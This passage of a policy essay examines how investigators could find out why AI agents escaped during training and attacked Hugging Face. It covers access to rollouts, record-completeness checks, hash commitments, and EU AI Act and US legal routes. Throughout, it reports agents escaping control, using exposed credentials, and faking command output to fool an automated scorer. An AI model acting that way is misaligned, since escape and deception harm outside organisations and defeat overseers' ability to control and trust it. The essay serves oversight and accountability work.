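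A longer METR project at Anthropic gives an idea of what deeper access involves, though it studied a different subject, how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 138 working days (2.5 × 11 × 5), compared with at most 18 (3 × 6) at OpenAI.

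But the public saw little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust. An investigation into causes could easily face similar redactions, because its main evidence would be the details of training.

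### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have reasonable grounds for limiting access. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Rollouts from security tasks can contain working attacks. Investigators can also have security problems. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

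Investigators can avoid much of the risk of leaks by working on the company's premises and using its computers. The weights and training data then never leave the building, and the company can review the investigators' notes for working attacks and trade secrets before they go. But everyone else has to trust a few people's account of what they saw, so it matters a great deal who chose them and whether they may describe what the company removed from their notes.

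A company could also run searches for investigators and give them only summary figures. For each family of tasks and each week of training, investigators might ask how many attempts used credentials that the task hadn't supplied, and how those attempts scored compared with others at the same task. The answers would show whether training rewarded the behavior, and the company wouldn't have to reveal the text of any task.

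Counts alone can be badly wrong, though. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million rollouts contain a break-in. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It reports about 10,900 break-ins, of which 900 are real:

900 / (900 + 10,000) ≈ 8%.

Someone therefore has to read a random sample of the flagged rollouts, which investigators could do on site. Counts can also reveal secrets, because an investigator who asks for a total with and without one family of tasks can work out how large that family is. Statistical agencies often handle this by withholding small numbers, but here a small number may be the most important finding. For example, three rollouts in which an agent earned a reward for attacking a real company would matter more than thousands of minor workarounds.

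The company's staff could run experiments on the model itself, following an agreed plan. Before anyone saw a result, the plan would specify the tasks suspected of causing the behavior, their replacements, the number of training runs and the test for the finished models. Investigators could choose the random seeds after the company had finalized its code, and receive the results of every run. This would make it harder for the company to repeat an experiment until it got the answer it wanted. The same approach would suit a model that is too dangerous to share, such as OpenAI's internal one. Investigators would choose the prompts, and the company's staff would run them.

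Cost is the strongest objection to ablations, but a much weaker objection to the other kinds of access. The Hugging Face investigation used roughly $400,000 of AI, a small sum for a leading developer. Retraining a frontier model could cost far more and would delay other work. Investigators could therefore start with searches and checkpoints, and ask for ablations only when an incident is serious and they have narrowed the suspected causes to a few families of tasks. However, if the developer pays for the ablations, it can also refuse to run them. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, a lot for a nonprofit, but an outside body can't use its money to make an unwilling developer do a training run.

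### Checking that records are complete

A developer can hand over incomplete records by accident, as Anthropic's first search showed, or on purpose, so investigators need their own ways to test the records.

METR checked how complete its transcripts from OpenAI were by picking 100 random messages from the message board and looking in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can't support a much more precise estimate, because if 3% of messages came from missing agents, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them turned up in the sample (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). METR also found that many transcripts lacked small parts of an agent's activity, and estimated that it had a little over 90% of the activity overall.

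Records that the developer doesn't control provide a stronger check. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's analysis found about 17,600 automated actions by the attackers. Investigators could try to match each action to an agent's transcript, and a group of unmatched actions would point to agents whose transcripts are missing. Hugging Face's records could also help investigators check what happened during training, because OpenAI's agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials during training in May, and Hugging Face may have traces of those attempts.

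For most training, no outside record exists, but the numbers still have to add up. If a run had 2,000 steps, with 128 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task, it should have produced

2,000 × 128 × 16 = 4,096,000 rollouts.

If the company supplies 3.9 million, it needs to explain what happened to the other 196,000. Investigators can also hide a few known examples in the database and see whether the company's search finds them.

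Documents and interviews can expose gaps in the numbers. For example, an employee might mention a group of tasks that is missing from the written list, which investigators could then look into. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it interviewed key employees and received written answers to its questions, along with unredacted internal documents that included a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team.

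Cryptography can show that nobody has changed the records since a certain date. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different string. The developer hashes every training example and rollout, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one string is left. The developer gives an outsider that string, which reveals nothing about the data. If an incident happens a year later, the developer can prove that a certain rollout was in the original set by supplying the rollout and one hash from each level. A billion rollouts need log₂(10⁹) ≈ 30 levels, so at 32 bytes each, those hashes total less than a kilobyte.

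But the developer could have left a dataset out before computing the string. To address this, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed in 2023 that developers also commit to their checkpoints. An inspector then picks a segment of training at random, reruns it from its starting checkpoint on the listed data, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The match is only approximate because of small differences between chips.

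How well this works depends on how much the developer has hidden. If a fraction f of the segments used unlisted data, the chance of catching at least one in k random checks is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1% of the segments are false, 100 random checks have about a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, but the chance falls to about 1% if only one segment in 10,000 is false. A small batch of harmful tasks could easily go unnoticed.

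A developer could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the committed data, that it trained the model on that data, but the method is far too slow for now. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million weights, and leading models are thousands of times larger.

Reinforcement learning is even harder to verify, because the model generates its own training text. An inspector could check that a checkpoint was reasonably likely to have produced the words in a rollout, but could not reproduce what a shared server or a website returned at the time. Agents can also falsify the record, as they did with command output in the Hugging Face case, and even a perfect cryptographic proof would certify the false output as part of the record. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools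 that record agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure.

### What the EU can demand

All the access described so far was voluntary. Anthropic notes that companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But a pledge gives investigators little power if a company refuses access.

The European Union has the broadest legal powers over access. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documents and information. If that information isn't enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August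 2, 2026, and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, including for incomplete or misleading answers. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep complete records, which voluntary agreements often don't. The Act doesn't expressly give the Commission the right to order ablations.

The AI Office has begun to use its powers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had given it voluntarily insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the EU's technology policy, did not name the companies but said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The office may therefore not learn why the agents tried to escape, even if it learns a lot about how they did it.

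On December 6, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission could open formal investigations in December or delay them until January, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents attacked any organizations based in the EU.

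Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers these incidents, because both companies' agents escaped during internal testing. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never released the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it has a good argument that the exemption applies. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Although the agents reached the real world, an accidental escape fits the Act's definition of such testing poorly, because the Act defines it as something a company does to gather data.

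Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release or use. The argument is easier to make for models that are on the market, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the Commission's powers covered only those models, it could demand detailed information about the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents, but little about the model behind the rest.

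### State laws and courts in the United States

US state laws mostly require reports, not access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The Hugging Face attack may not count, because most of the law's definitions of such an incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to bring it out. The agents' faked command output might qualify, but OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and that the fakes were small tests. Even a required report can be a short statement without transcripts or training records.

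SB 53 applies even to models that a company uses only internally, because large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and these employees may know things about training that no investigator thought to ask about.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company keeps good training records and investigates its incidents, but one covering the company's whole safety program may not have time to trace one behavior to its source.

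Federal bodies can demand more in a particular case. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. In September, the US Senate received written testimony about the Hugging Face attack from METR's president, Chris Painter. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible. Federal prosecutors can obtain records through a grand jury, but grand jury proceedings are secret, and prosecutors would be looking for evidence of a crime, which may have little to do with how a model learned its behavior.

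A civil lawsuit could get closer to the training records. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in a US federal court, it could demand documents and data that were relevant to its claim and proportionate to the case. The claim would depend largely on what OpenAI could have foreseen, so rollouts from May and June, their scores, and staff discussions of them would probably be relevant. OpenAI has already given one opponent in court machines on which to search its training data, in the copyright case that *The New York Times* brought in 2023.

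Courts normally order companies to hand over records that already exist. A judge might allow experts to test an existing model under supervision, but would be much less likely to order OpenAI to train a new one without the suspected tasks. OpenAI could ask for a protective order to keep its trade secrets confidential. Hugging Face's experts might then learn more about the cause than any other outsiders but be unable to publish what they found. A settlement could also end the case before they finished investigating.
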